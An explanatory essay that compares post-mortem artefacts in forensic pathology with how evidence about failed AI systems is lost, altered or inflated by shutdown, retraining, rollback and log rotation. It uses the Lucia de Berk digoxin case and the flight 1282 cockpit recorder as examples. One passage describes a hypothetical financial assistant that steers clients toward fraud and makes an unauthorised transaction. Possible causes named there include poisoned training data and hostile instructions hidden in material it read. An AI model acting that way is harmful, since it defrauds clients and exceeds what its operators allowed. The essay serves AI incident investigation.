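# Post-mortem artefacts and the examination of AI systems after shutdown or modification

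## Changes after death and the parts of an AI system

Forensic pathologists examine a body to learn how a person died, but the body has changed since death, and some of the changes are misleading. For example, the concentration of certain drugs in the blood rises after death, so a laboratory can report a higher level than the person had when the heart stopped. People who investigate failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also tend to start late. By then, the operator may have switched the system off, trained it further, gone back to an earlier version or deleted old records. These changes might make the system look different, or worse, when investigators examine it.

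The comparison is an analogy that no established result supports. The nearest research field, AI forensics, grew out of the examination of computers and disks. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) extends existing standards for digital evidence to AI systems, which contain kinds of evidence that those standards do not describe in detail. Pathologists have had much longer to catalogue how evidence misleads, so their examples come first here.

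### Artefacts in a body

A post-mortem artefact is a feature of the evidence that death, delay, handling or testing produces and that an examiner can mistake for a sign of the cause. Mirza and Makhdoom (1998), in *Importance of Correct Interpretation of Postmortem Artifacts in Medicolegal Autopsies*, found artefacts in 229 (29%) of 780 autopsies at a Karachi mortuary in 1995. Decay accounted for 78 of them and rough handling for 40. In ten decomposed bodies, a tight collar had pressed a groove into the neck that resembled a strangulation mark. In 15 other bodies, the person who opened the skull had fractured it.

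The most familiar example is the settling of blood. Once the heart stops, gravity draws blood into the lowest parts of the body and the skin there turns red-purple, usually within two hours. *Livor Mortis and Forensic Dermatology* (Cohen, Moss and Prahlow, 2025) describes bruises as the most common look-alike and notes that the Chinese judge Song Ci described the difference in 1247. *Lateralized hypostasis of the head on post mortem CT* explains that cutting into the patch usually distinguishes the two. The pattern stops shifting after roughly eight to twelve hours, so if a body lies on its side and the whole back is discoloured, someone has moved it.

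Alcohol can appear in the blood of a person who drank none, because bacteria ferment glucose after death. *Difficulties associated with the interpretation of postmortem toxicology* (Stephenson, Van Den Heuvel and colleagues, 2024) gives 70 mg/dL as the usual upper end for alcohol produced this way, not far below the English drink-driving limit of 80. In badly decomposed bodies it can reach 220. Drugs can also move within the body after death, which is called post-mortem redistribution. For example, heart muscle that has taken up a drug releases it into the blood in the heart, so a sample taken there gives a falsely high reading.

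Changes after death can cause errors in either direction. Stephenson and colleagues cite a study in which levels of antipsychotic drugs in leg blood rose or fell by up to 40% between a body's arrival at the mortuary and the autopsy. *Total-body CT and MR features of postmortem change in in-hospital deaths* warns that changes after death can hide real disease as well as imitate it.

### Where an AI system could hold evidence

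An AI system includes a model, which in most assistants is a large language model, and a serving system, which is the hardware, software and settings that run the model and deliver its answers. The model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. In use, the model receives a context window, which is all the text available to it at that moment, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any search results. It answers one token, or small piece of text, at a time.

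An agent is a model connected to tools it can act with, such as a browser or a command line. It may keep memory files for its own later use. It may also search a retrieval store, a collection of documents from which the software copies passages into the context window. Logs record some of the activity in all these parts. The model's weights result from its training data.

A failure can start in almost any of these places. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, a hostile instruction hidden in something the assistant read, an update to the model, or a weak check on the transaction tool. Testing these explanations requires examining different parts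 of the system, and some parts disappear much faster than others.

The table compares the parts across four common events: shutdown, retraining (further training that changes the weights), rollback (a return to an earlier version) and log rotation (the routine deletion or overwriting of old records to make room for new ones).

| Part | Shutdown | Retraining | Rollback | Log rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
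| Weights | File survives | Old weights survive only in a checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint returns; the faulty one may go | No effect |
| Context window | Vanishes unless a log holds it | No effect on saved copies | Standing instructions may revert | Deletes saved copies |
| Serving system | Working memory empties; settings files survive | New model may run under new settings | Settings may revert | Deletes the record of past settings |
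| Tools | Open sessions and unfinished calls end | No direct effect | Tool definitions may revert; outside effects remain | Deletes the record of what tools returned |
| Memory and retrieval stores | Files survive | No direct effect | Recent entries may vanish | Deletes traces of earlier contents |
| Logs | Entries not yet on disk vanish | Old entries describe a superseded model | Entries from two versions sit together | Oldest entries go |
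| Training data | No effect | New data may join or replace the old | No effect | May delete records of the training run |

Restoring an earlier version is a sensible way to protect users after a failure, but the operator loses the version that failed unless its checkpoint is kept. Tools present a different problem because they usually connect to systems that somebody else owns. For example, shutting down an agent does not preserve the web page it was reading.

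### Loss, alteration and inflation

Evidence can be lost when an AI system is restarted after a shutdown. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's machine. They read its code, then performed actions one at a time and compared copies of the disk from before and after each. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, and it does this early in start-up. So an owner who stops a misbehaving assistant on Monday and restarts it on Thursday to see what went wrong erases Monday's log. The loss is only partial, since OpenClaw keeps transcripts of conversations and tool calls in another folder. But the logs can also list the tools available to the model in a given run, and OpenClaw does not reliably keep that list anywhere else.

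Alteration means that the evidence survives but has changed. OpenClaw keeps a file of facts about its user (time zone, current projects, preferences). The file grows as the two interact, and its contents can feed into the context window. An investigator who opens it a week after an incident reads a later version, and nothing looks wrong. Gruber and Hilgert could recover earlier contents from transcripts where the agent had read or edited the file, but a change the user made by hand leaves no such trace. As with settled blood, a discrepancy can be informative. For example, a tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone tampered with the transcript.

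Inflation means that a quantity looks larger than it was. In AI systems the plainest route to it is uneven deletion. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a guide from an open-source project for monitoring software, advises that a service whose requests mostly succeed needs to keep only a sample of its records. OpenTelemetry's *Tail-based sampling* describes a set-up that keeps every failed activity on top of such a sample. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 tasks and fails at 50 of them, a rate of 0.5%. If the system keeps all 50 failures and one in a hundred of the successes, about 150 records remain, and a third of them are failures. In general, if $f$ is the true failure rate and $s$ the share of successes kept, the rate in the surviving records is

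$$\frac{f}{f + s(1-f)}.$$

Anyone who knows $s$ can correct for this with simple arithmetic, but an examiner who assumes the surviving records are complete will conclude that the agent failed a third of its tasks.

Retention rules can have the same effect more slowly. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the company by default deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, but keeps those that its classifiers flag as violations of its usage policy for up to two years. Six months after an incident, the surviving exchanges should therefore be mostly flagged ones, though this is an inference from the two periods and Anthropic gives no figures for it.

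The inflation in the logs has a different cause from the inflation in heart blood. Drug moves from the muscle into the heart blood, so the sample really does contain more of it. In the logs, the number of failures stays the same, but their share rises because the successes around them disappear.

All of these are changes in the evidence, which radiologists who scan the dead have to distinguish from errors in the test. *Postmortem imaging as a complementary tool for the investigation of cardiac death* (Michaud, Genet and colleagues, 2019) describes how a metal heart valve causes streaks on a scan without any change in the body. A clot that formed after death is a real change, and it can be mistaken for the embolism that killed the patient. For an AI system, the equivalent of the streaks would be an examiner running unaltered weights under the wrong settings and getting an answer the system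 never gave. A retrieval store updated since the incident would be the equivalent of the clot, because even a correctly run test on it would return a misleading result.

An examiner can easily check whether a model's weights have changed since the failure by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If today's hash matches the one from the day of the failure, the weights are unchanged and any new behaviour comes from somewhere else.

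Examining evidence can change it. *Fake gunshot wounds in the skull* (Kaliszan, Dalewski and colleagues, 2020) describes a murder case in which the victim's skull had three round holes, each half a centimetre wide, that looked like small-calibre gunshot wounds. But the membrane under the bone was intact, and there was no bullet. Interviews with the searchers and a recording of the search revealed that they had pushed pointed steel probes into the mud where the head lay, and the tip of a probe fitted the holes. Restarting OpenClaw to find out why it failed is the same kind of mistake. The restart can erase a log, and if nobody records the restart, later examiners can't tell whether the log ever existed.

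### The argument from exact copying

There is good reason to think that the comparison fails altogether. A toxicologist has a single body, which has been changing since death, and *Postmortem Toxicology* (2023) can offer only partial remedies for artefacts, such as taking several specimens from controlled sites. A file of weights stored on a disk does not ferment, and nothing in it moves from one place to another. Its holder can copy it bit for bit, confirm the copy with a hash, and run it ten thousand times from an identical start. If an examiner spoils one copy, there is another. On this view, post-mortem artefacts are a chemical problem that investigators of AI systems can avoid simply by keeping their files.

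The argument can be made precise. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one step of an agent's work as

$$Y = D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S),\, R\big).$$

Here $P_\theta$ stands for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the possible next tokens, given the state $S$ of the system. $D_\lambda$ is the procedure that picks tokens from those probabilities, with settings $\lambda$, and $R$ is the state of the random-number generator it uses. If all of these stay the same, and the hardware does its arithmetic in the same way, the output $Y$ is the same every time, because the random numbers also come from a program and can be reproduced.

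The reply begins from the same equation. Copying the weights fixes only $\theta$, while $S$ covers many things, few of which are in a checkpoint. Hydari and Iqbal include the user's goal, the conversation, memory and retrieved material, the available tools, and the environment, including files, databases, web pages and the time of day. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask developers to retain the complete inputs and outputs of every component, and details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

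OpenClaw, for example, does not permanently store the context window that the model received. When Gruber and Hilgert asked it to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks, depending on the context. They could not get identical behaviour across runs even after fixing everything in their control. This does not contradict the equation, because outside companies supplied models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash over the network, so they had neither the weights nor the random-number generator. Most people who investigate somebody else's model will be in the same position.

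Differences in arithmetic can also change a system's answers. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and with how many requests the system handles at once. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the system picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this effect across 12 combinations of hardware and load, including runs with all random choice switched off. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that in those tests, at a common 16-bit precision, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Higher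 precision largely removes the variation, but a rerun at higher precision may not reproduce the run that failed, even if the rerun itself is repeatable. These figures come from tests rather than incidents, and a robust fault might well appear under all 12 set-ups.

An exact copy also helps only those who can get one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a provider may update or retire a model without notice between the incident and the investigation. In their hypothetical case, the regulator has only transcripts and version names, and learns afterwards that the model has already changed. They propose version attestation, a verifiable, dated link between a behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it.

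The strength of the argument from copying therefore depends on where the fault was. If poisoned training examples put it into the weights, a saved checkpoint still has it, and the right prompt should bring it out. If the fault appeared only when one version of a document was combined with a particular instruction, the same checkpoint may behave normally, which would be little evidence about the incident. Investigators don't know at the start which of these happened, and only actual cases can show how common each is.

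## A drug level measured after death: the Lucia de Berk case

In June 2004 an appeal court in The Hague found the nurse Lucia de Berk guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders of hospital patients. Much of the case depended on the death of one baby, and the claim that she was murdered was based on the level of digoxin, a heart drug, in fluid from her body. In 2010 another court acquitted de Berk on every count. Part of the dispute was about how drugs move inside a dead body.

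### How drugs move after death

A living cell uses energy to keep its contents apart from its surroundings. Once the heart stops, the cell gets no more oxygen and runs short of ATP, the molecule that supplies this energy. *Postmortem redistribution of drugs* (Abdelaal, Hegazy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the cell then breaks down. The pumps that move sodium out of the cell and potassium in stop working, so sodium builds up, the cell swells and potassium escapes. The cell also switches to metabolism that needs no oxygen and produces lactic acid. Stephenson and colleagues give a pH of about 7.4 for blood in life and as low as 5.5 after death (a lower pH is more acidic). Membranes inside the cell then break and release enzymes that digest it, and any drug the cell was holding can leave.

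After death, drugs diffuse from places where they are concentrated to places where they are not. Unabsorbed medicine in the stomach can seep into nearby organs. The lungs have a huge surface and a very thin membrane, so drugs pass quickly from them into the veins that lead to the left side of the heart. Drugs in the liver reach the right side of the heart through the large vein that drains the liver. Digoxin and related drugs collect in heart muscle and leak from it into the blood inside the heart. Most of this diffusion happens in the first hours, before the body decays. Rigor mortis also squeezes a little blood out of the heart, and attempts at resuscitation can move more.

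How far a drug's level can rise depends largely on its volume of distribution:

$$V_d = \frac{\text{amount of drug in the body}}{\text{concentration in the plasma}}$$

A 70 kg adult has about three litres of plasma, the liquid part of blood. If a drug's volume of distribution is 3 litres per kilogram, the drug behaves as though it were dissolved in 210 litres of plasma. So only about 1.4% of it is in the plasma, and the tissues hold nearly all the rest. If another 1.4% of the drug leaks from the tissues into the plasma, the level there doubles. Stephenson and colleagues put the threshold for likely redistribution at 3 to 4 litres per kilogram.

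They also report that drug concentrations in blood from different sites in one body have differed up to seven-fold. Concentrations of the antidepressant imipramine differed by as much as 760% between blood from the lung vessels and blood from a peripheral vein. Levels can also fall after death, as the earlier figures for antipsychotic drugs showed. One reason is that when a person dies soon after an overdose, the tissues may not have finished absorbing the drug, so it keeps diffusing out of the blood.

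### The ratio of heart blood to femoral blood

Toxicologists try to estimate redistribution by dividing the drug's concentration in heart blood by its concentration in blood from the femoral vein, in the thigh. Because the heart is closer than the thigh to the organs that store drugs, a ratio above 1 should mean that some of the drug has leaked into the heart blood.

The ratio of central to peripheral blood concentration is a poor predictor of redistribution. Abdelaal and colleagues note ratios above 1 for salicylate and tramadol, which are not known to redistribute, and attribute them to chance, anatomy or ordinary differences between arteries and veins. After an acute overdose, the ratio can fall below 1 because the drug has not yet spread through the body. Drug levels in femoral blood can also rise after death, which makes it an unreliable baseline, and pathologists differ in how they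 draw it. There is also no agreed ratio at which redistribution counts as large.

Abdelaal and colleagues reproduce a comparison of thirteen drugs that shows the ratio's limits. The painkiller tramadol and the antidepressant sertraline had similar average ratios, 1.1 and 1.3. But the concentration in the liver was 1.6 times that in peripheral blood for tramadol and 97 times for sertraline. A liver with that much sertraline could release a great deal of it, though the concentration alone doesn't show that it did.

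A more basic problem is that the ratio compares drug levels in two places at the same time, so it doesn't directly measure redistribution, which is a change in one place over time. To measure that change, a toxicologist needs a sample from before death, which is rarely available unless the person died in hospital.

### The baby's death and the gauzes

The baby died at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague in the early hours of 4 September 2001. She was almost six months old, had serious heart and lung problems, and had undergone heart surgery in July. According to *Lucia de B* (Derksen, 2006), a book criticising the conviction, her doctors certified a natural death. The next morning a nurse told her superior that de Berk had been present at too many emergencies, and the hospital withdrew the certificate.

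Pathologists performed two autopsies. Grimbergen, Groenhuijsen and Vogelzang (2007), in *Rapport van het driemanschap in de zaak tegen mevrouw de B*, the official review of the investigation, date the hospital's autopsy to about 1 p.m. on the day of death. The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) began the forensic autopsy at about 10.30 a.m. on 6 September, about 55 hours after she died.

Investigators first suspected potassium poisoning because the level in the child's eye fluid was high. However, potassium leaks out of dying cells, and examiners use its steady rise in eye fluid to estimate the time of death. *Milošević en het Maasmeisje* (Croon, 2014) reports that the toxicologist Donald Uges, an expert in the case, thought the NFI had overlooked the timing of the sample. He said it dated from the fourth day after death, when potassium is naturally as high as it is on the first day after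 a poisoning. That timing does not fit an autopsy on 6 September, so either somebody drew the fluid later or Uges misremembered by a day or so. Even at 55 hours after death, the natural rise would have been well under way. Derksen notes that staff had also taken blood at 2.10 a.m., 36 minutes before the child's collapse, and that its potassium was normal. This doesn't rule out an injection in the minutes that followed, but it doesn't support poisoning either.

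The digoxin readings came from a few drops of bloody fluid that the pathologist pressed out of gauzes found inside the body at the forensic autopsy. *The DIGOXIN “EVIDENCE”*, a page by campaigners for de Berk, adds that a police officer produced the gauzes in a jar almost a year after the death. Laboratories measured digoxin in the fluid by several methods. Grimbergen and colleagues confirm the campaigners' three readings and add one from a laboratory in Strasbourg. The last column of the table subtracts 5.1, a correction for redistribution that the experts disputed.

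| Method | What it detects | Reading (micrograms per litre) | Reading minus 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMIT 2000, an immunoassay | Digoxin and similar substances | 22 | 16.9 |
| IMx, an immunoassay | Digoxin and similar substances | 25 | 19.9 |
| HPLC-MS, at the NFI | Digoxin only | 7 | 1.9 |
| HPLC-MS/MS, in Strasbourg | Digoxin only | 7.4 | 2.3 |

Doctors who prescribe digoxin aim for roughly 1 to 2 micrograms per litre, and signs of poisoning can appear above 2.5. These figures come from Frederik de Wolff, the toxicologist whose evidence did most to convict de Berk, although her own defence had proposed him. According to the campaigners, de Wolff put the lethal level at more than 15. By these thresholds, the immunoassay readings were lethal even after the correction, but the correction lowered the HPLC readings from toxic to harmless.

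### Why the court believed the higher readings

An immunoassay measures digoxin using antibodies, proteins that bind to molecules of a particular shape. The antibodies can also bind to molecules that resemble digoxin, including its breakdown products and natural substances in the body called digoxin-like immunoreactive substances, which infants are especially likely to have. High-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) forces a sample through a column that separates its ingredients, and a mass spectrometer then identifies each one by its mass, so similar molecules aren't counted as digoxin. If the HPLC reading of 7 was right, about 70% of what the immunoassays registered was something other than digoxin.

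The court nevertheless took the average of the two immunoassays. De Wolff had testified that such close results from two different techniques made it "100% certain" that the substance was digoxin. Agreement between methods is good evidence when they have different weaknesses, but here the same look-alike molecules could raise both results. Derksen compares relying on such agreement to buying several copies of one newspaper to check a football score. Investigators of AI systems could make the same mistake by treating two monitoring tools as independent when both read the same incomplete log.

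De Wolff later explained to Grimbergen and colleagues why he preferred the older tests. He described HPLC as the way to establish that the substance is digoxin, and immunoassay as the better way to measure how much there is. Hospitals use immunoassays every day to measure digoxin, but in fresh serum or plasma from patients known to take it. Amitava Dasgupta, a toxicologist who has published widely on digoxin tests, told the campaigners that the court had to use the figure of 7, partly because immunoassays can be unreliable in other fluids. De Wolff's position looks weak here, because a test cannot measure the amount of a substance if it also counts others.

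### The sample and the freezer

Even a perfect test result would have been hard to interpret, because the fluid came from the abdominal cavity. It was neither heart blood nor femoral blood, and no reference figures exist for it. The forensic pathologist insisted that it should not be called blood. Nobody established where the gauzes came from, and the pathologist who performed the hospital's autopsy said that he did not use them. There was therefore no proper chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. Uges also objected that the blood on the gauze had dried. Drying raises the drug's concentration by removing water but not the drug, whereas other body fluids mixed into the sample could have lowered it.

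Freezing and thawing may also have affected the result. The campaigners write that laboratories froze and thawed the material four times over three years, a figure that Grimbergen and colleagues do not give. The campaigners also cite an April 2004 letter in which the NFI's own toxicologist warned the Strasbourg laboratory of this possibility. The direction of any error is unknown. The NFI obtained its 7 in 2002 and Strasbourg its 7.4 in 2004, which suggests that little changed between those tests but does not rule out earlier damage.

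The Strasbourg report reached the NFI on 22 June 2004, four days after the judgment. The NFI's toxicologist did not forward it to the prosecution for two years, on the grounds that the case was closed. Grimbergen and colleagues found no bad faith but judged this wrong, because it was not the toxicologist's role to decide whether the result helped the defence.

### The disputed subtraction

The figure of 5.1 micrograms per litre comes from a 1989 study by Gideon Koren, a toxicologist in Toronto, and colleagues. They compared digoxin levels before and after death in 27 children who had been taking the drug, and this was the average rise. Derksen subtracted it from the HPLC readings and got ordinary treatment levels.

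De Wolff and the NFI's toxicologist replied that Koren had used immunoassays, so part of the 5.1 might not be digoxin. De Wolff compared subtracting it from an HPLC reading to subtracting guilders from euros. Derksen cited a 1999 study in which digoxin-like substances hardly increased after death, and argued that the rise Koren measured must therefore have been mostly digoxin. The NFI's toxicologist did not accept this, because immunoassays also detect breakdown products.

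A simpler objection to the subtraction is that 5.1 is an average. If this child's level rose by 2, it would have been 5 at death, which is toxic. A rise of 8 would give a negative concentration, which is impossible. Koren did not treat the figure as a constant either, and told the campaigners that levels can rise several-fold and that the rise can be much larger after 48 hours than after 24. The study therefore supports a wide range of possible levels at death, not a single corrected reading.

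De Wolff also argued that redistribution could not have happened here, because it requires more drug in the tissues than in the blood. Strasbourg had found 10.2 in the kidneys, 4.7 in the brain and none in the liver, against 7.4 in the fluid. Koren disagreed. Only about 0.4% of the body's digoxin is in the blood, so a small leak from the tissues can raise the blood level dramatically, and nobody had measured the level in the muscles, which hold most of the drug. Koren thought the zero in the liver must be an artefact, since so much blood flows through that organ. The campaigners concluded from the same zero that nobody could have injected the child an hour or so before she died. The zero is weak evidence for any of these three incompatible conclusions.

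Koren estimated the level before death at 1 to 3 and called it "quite shocking" to treat the later reading as proof of poisoning. Grimbergen and colleagues declined to say who was right. They concluded that experts disagreed on a material point and that this disagreement had not come up at trial. They did not blame the prosecution for this, because the defence had also accepted that the child died of digoxin poisoning.

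Redistribution does not explain why the child had any digoxin in her body when she had not been prescribed it for weeks. It can move a drug and so exaggerate its level in one place, but it cannot create the drug. De Wolff pressed this point, and it is the prosecution's best argument. The campaigners suggest that some digoxin remained in her organs from treatment before the operation, and that little is known about how long it persists there. That is possible, but they offer no measurement to show it.

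### From the reading to the conviction, and back

The court relied heavily on the reading. Its toxicologists estimated that a fatal dose would have acted within 60 to 90 minutes. The court noticed that the child's monitor was off during part of that period and inferred that de Berk had switched it off to hide an injection. The court used a table that listed the monitor's values every 15 minutes. Derksen examined the continuous graphs instead and found a gap of about 28 minutes, from roughly 1.20 to 1.48 a.m., which fits the time that two doctors spent examining the child in another room.

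The hospital's autopsy also counted against poisoning. It described the heart as moderately dilated, whereas digoxin poisoning would be expected to leave it contracted. De Wolff had not seen the autopsy report before he testified. He read it later and did not change his conclusion.

Reopening the case was difficult because Dutch law required a circumstance that the trial judges had not known about and that would probably have led to an acquittal. An advocate-general, who advises the Supreme Court, consulted new experts. *Lucia is vrij, maar nog lang niet vrijgesproken*, an article from April 2008, reports that they found the child had died of exhaustion after a long shortage of oxygen. The advocate-general accepted natural death as a real possibility but still considered it proven that the child had received digoxin outside her agreed medication. In October 2008 the Supreme Court sent the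 case to the appeal court in Arnhem for a complete retrial (de Volkskrant, 2008). A de Volkskrant editorial, *Deskundigen maken het de rechter moeilijk* (2008), welcomed the court's willingness to treat a new interpretation of old evidence as a new fact.

The Arnhem court asked for more expert work on the digoxin. Metta (2009), in *The court of Arnhem, no incongruous questions "yet"*, a campaigner's account of the interim decision, notes that the court still considered it contentious whether the fluid from the gauzes was representative. In March 2010 the prosecution asked for an acquittal, according to Skipr's *Chronologisch overzicht zaak Lucia de B*. RNZ's *Dutch nurse acquitted of killings* (2010) reported that the court acquitted her in April, finding no evidence of a crime in any of the ten cases. The court did not need to determine how much each of the four errors had contributed to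 the readings, and the acquittal left that question open.

### The Toronto baby deaths

An earlier digoxin case in Toronto, Koren's own city, ended differently. Between mid-1980 and March 1981, an unusual number of babies died on the heart wards of the Hospital for Sick Children. Police charged a nurse, Susan Nelles, with four murders, but a judge dismissed the charges in 1982. Experts disputed the digoxin readings because levels can rise after death and immunoassays react to other substances, objections that were raised again in The Hague. A royal commission led by the judge Samuel Grange heard these arguments and still concluded that somebody had killed eight of the babies with digoxin, though no court has convicted anyone.

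The same artefacts could have occurred in both cities, so that fact alone cannot decide either case. Each case depends on whether the artefacts were large enough in those samples to turn a harmless level into the one the laboratory reported. If HPLC had measured 150 micrograms per litre in the Dutch baby, redistribution would still have occurred, but poisoning would have been much harder to doubt.

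Grange's conclusion remains disputed too. In *The Nurses Are Innocent* (2011), the physician Gavin Hamilton argued that a chemical from the rubber parts of syringes and drips had produced false digoxin readings, and that there had been no murders. His argument requires both that the chemical can produce false readings and that these babies' samples contained enough of it to account for theirs.

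## Recordings lost after an airliner emergency and a Tesla crash

Machines can lose evidence when they are left running, unlike a body, which changes after death because its heart has stopped. In January 2024 an airliner's cockpit recorder erased its recording of an emergency because it kept running after the plane had landed. In a fatal crash in 2019, a Tesla marked its own copy of the crash data for deletion within minutes, and switching on its computer later risked destroying that copy permanently.

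### The cockpit voice recorder of flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug came off the side of the cabin. A door plug is a panel that fills the space for an unused exit. The pilots put on oxygen masks, turned back and landed safely. Eight people had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the accident in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

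A cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, radio calls and other sounds on the flight deck. The one on this aircraft held at least two hours of audio. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) that a recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and runs until the power goes off or somebody deactivates it. Once full, it overwrites the oldest audio, much as log rotation on a computer replaces old log files.

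Alaska Airlines' manual required the pilots to pull the recorder's circuit breaker as soon as possible after securing the aircraft, but they did not. Two days later, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that it was "a very chaotic event" and that maintenance staff went to get the recorder "right at about the two-hour mark" (Cyprus Mail, *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder*, 2024). The times in the NTSB's final report suggest that they went much later. The plug came off at 5.12 p.m., and the surviving audio starts at 6.31 p.m. Since the recorder held at least two hours of audio, it must have run until 8.31 p.m. or later, more than three hours after the plug came off. Pulling the breaker by about 7.10 p.m. would have saved the audio of the emergency.

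A catastrophic crash tends to preserve the recording because it cuts the power, whereas after a safe landing the power stays on and the recorder can keep overwriting old audio. The NTSB lists 22 of its investigations since October 2018, including this one, that were hampered by overwritten audio. Ten of them were runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be, and after many such events the planes carry on. The surviving recordings should therefore over-represent the worst accidents, and a study of how crews cope with emergencies that used only those recordings would include too few of the crews who coped well. Deleting logs of an AI system's successes more often than logs of its failures inflates its measured failure rate in the same way.

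### What the missing audio would have answered

The investigators found the main cause without the audio. Marks on the recovered plug and the undamaged bolt holes showed that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving upward were missing, and a Boeing photograph showed the plug closed without them. The plug had moved upward by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free. The flight data recorder, a separate device that stores measurements such as altitude, had kept more than 68 hours of data.

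The audio mattered for the narrower question of why the captain and a flight attendant could not reach each other over the interphone. They tried several times while the pilots were wearing their masks. The rushing air was very loud, but the NTSB could not determine whether anything else had contributed. The remedy could have been different equipment, a new procedure or better training, depending on the cause.

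Another piece of evidence was missing because nobody had created it. Boeing's workers had opened the plug in the factory to repair some rivets without making the removal record that the company's process required, and none of the personnel said they knew who had opened the plug. Longer recordings and stricter preservation rules cannot recover a record that was never made, including when an AI agent's operator never logged its tool calls.

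### From two hours to 25

The NTSB first recommended 25-hour recorders in October 2018, after a near-disaster in San Francisco the previous year. An Air Canada jet had lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flown over two waiting planes before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the audio.

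European and international standards have required 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new heavy airliners since January 2021. In the United States, a law that Congress passed in May 2024 requires them on airliners built since 16 May 2025. The FAA issued its own rule on 2 February 2026, which extends the requirement to other new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder, in stages up to 2029. Existing airliners, including the one on flight 1282, have until 16 May 2030. The law sets that deadline directly, so no further rule is needed, as the FAA reminded operators in August 2026 in *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders*.

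In a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. Replacing the recorders in the roughly 23,000 existing aircraft that carry them would cost about $580 million, which is one reason the FAA left those aircraft out of its rule. Pilots and their unions objected on privacy grounds. A 25-hour recording can include earlier flights unrelated to the accident, and they feared that employers or prosecutors would use it against crews. The FAA replied that its regulations bar it from using the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. However, it has no control over what airlines do with recorders they own.

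Even 25 hours of recording may not be enough. In the San Francisco case, notification took 46 hours. A 25-hour recorder might still have held the audio, because recorders don't run while the aircraft is unpowered, but it could have overwritten the audio if the aircraft was busy. In a 2013 incident in Austin, notification took four days.

Everybody on flight 1282 knew at once that something had gone wrong, so a better procedure would probably have preserved the audio. Alaska Airlines has since added the breaker to the pilots' emergency handbook and to the checklists of dispatchers, duty officers and maintenance staff, so the task no longer falls to two pilots alone just after an emergency.

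### The US rule on wreckage and recordings

The airline already had a legal duty to protect the audio under a federal regulation, 49 CFR 830.10 (eCFR, *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*). After an accident or reportable incident, the operator must preserve the wreckage, cargo, mail and all records "to the extent possible", including flight, maintenance and voice recordings, until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. The operator must also keep its internal documents about the event until the NTSB allows otherwise.

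Until the NTSB takes custody, nobody may move or disturb the wreckage, mail or cargo except as needed to remove people who are injured or trapped, protect the wreckage from further damage, or protect the public from injury. If something has to be moved, those responsible must, if possible, record its original position and condition, and any significant impact marks, in sketches, notes and photographs.

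Leaving wreckage undisturbed is the right default, but a voice recorder left running in a powered aircraft records over the evidence. The US regulation requires operators to preserve recordings but does not mention switching the recorder off, whereas the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Part 12* allows a person to disconnect or deactivate it. In 2003 the FAA advised American operators to add disconnecting the recorder to their checklists. The NTSB now wants the FAA to require such procedures because the advice has not worked.

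Rules against altering a failed AI system, such as the one in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, could have the same problem, because a system that nobody touches may keep deleting its old logs.

### What the Tesla recorded and deleted

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. McGee dropped a phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla in Benavides v. Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective.

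In a crash, the car's computer gathers its data into a package that Tesla calls a snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car usually compresses the snapshot and sends it wirelessly to Tesla, where software unpacks it and distributes the files across the company's servers. Tesla can then make an "augmented video" of what the car's systems were detecting and commanding before the crash. *Tesla withheld data, lied, misdirected police* (2025), from Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that is very critical of Tesla, reports that this snapshot included video, messages between the car's components and data from its event recorder. The car uploaded it within about three minutes.

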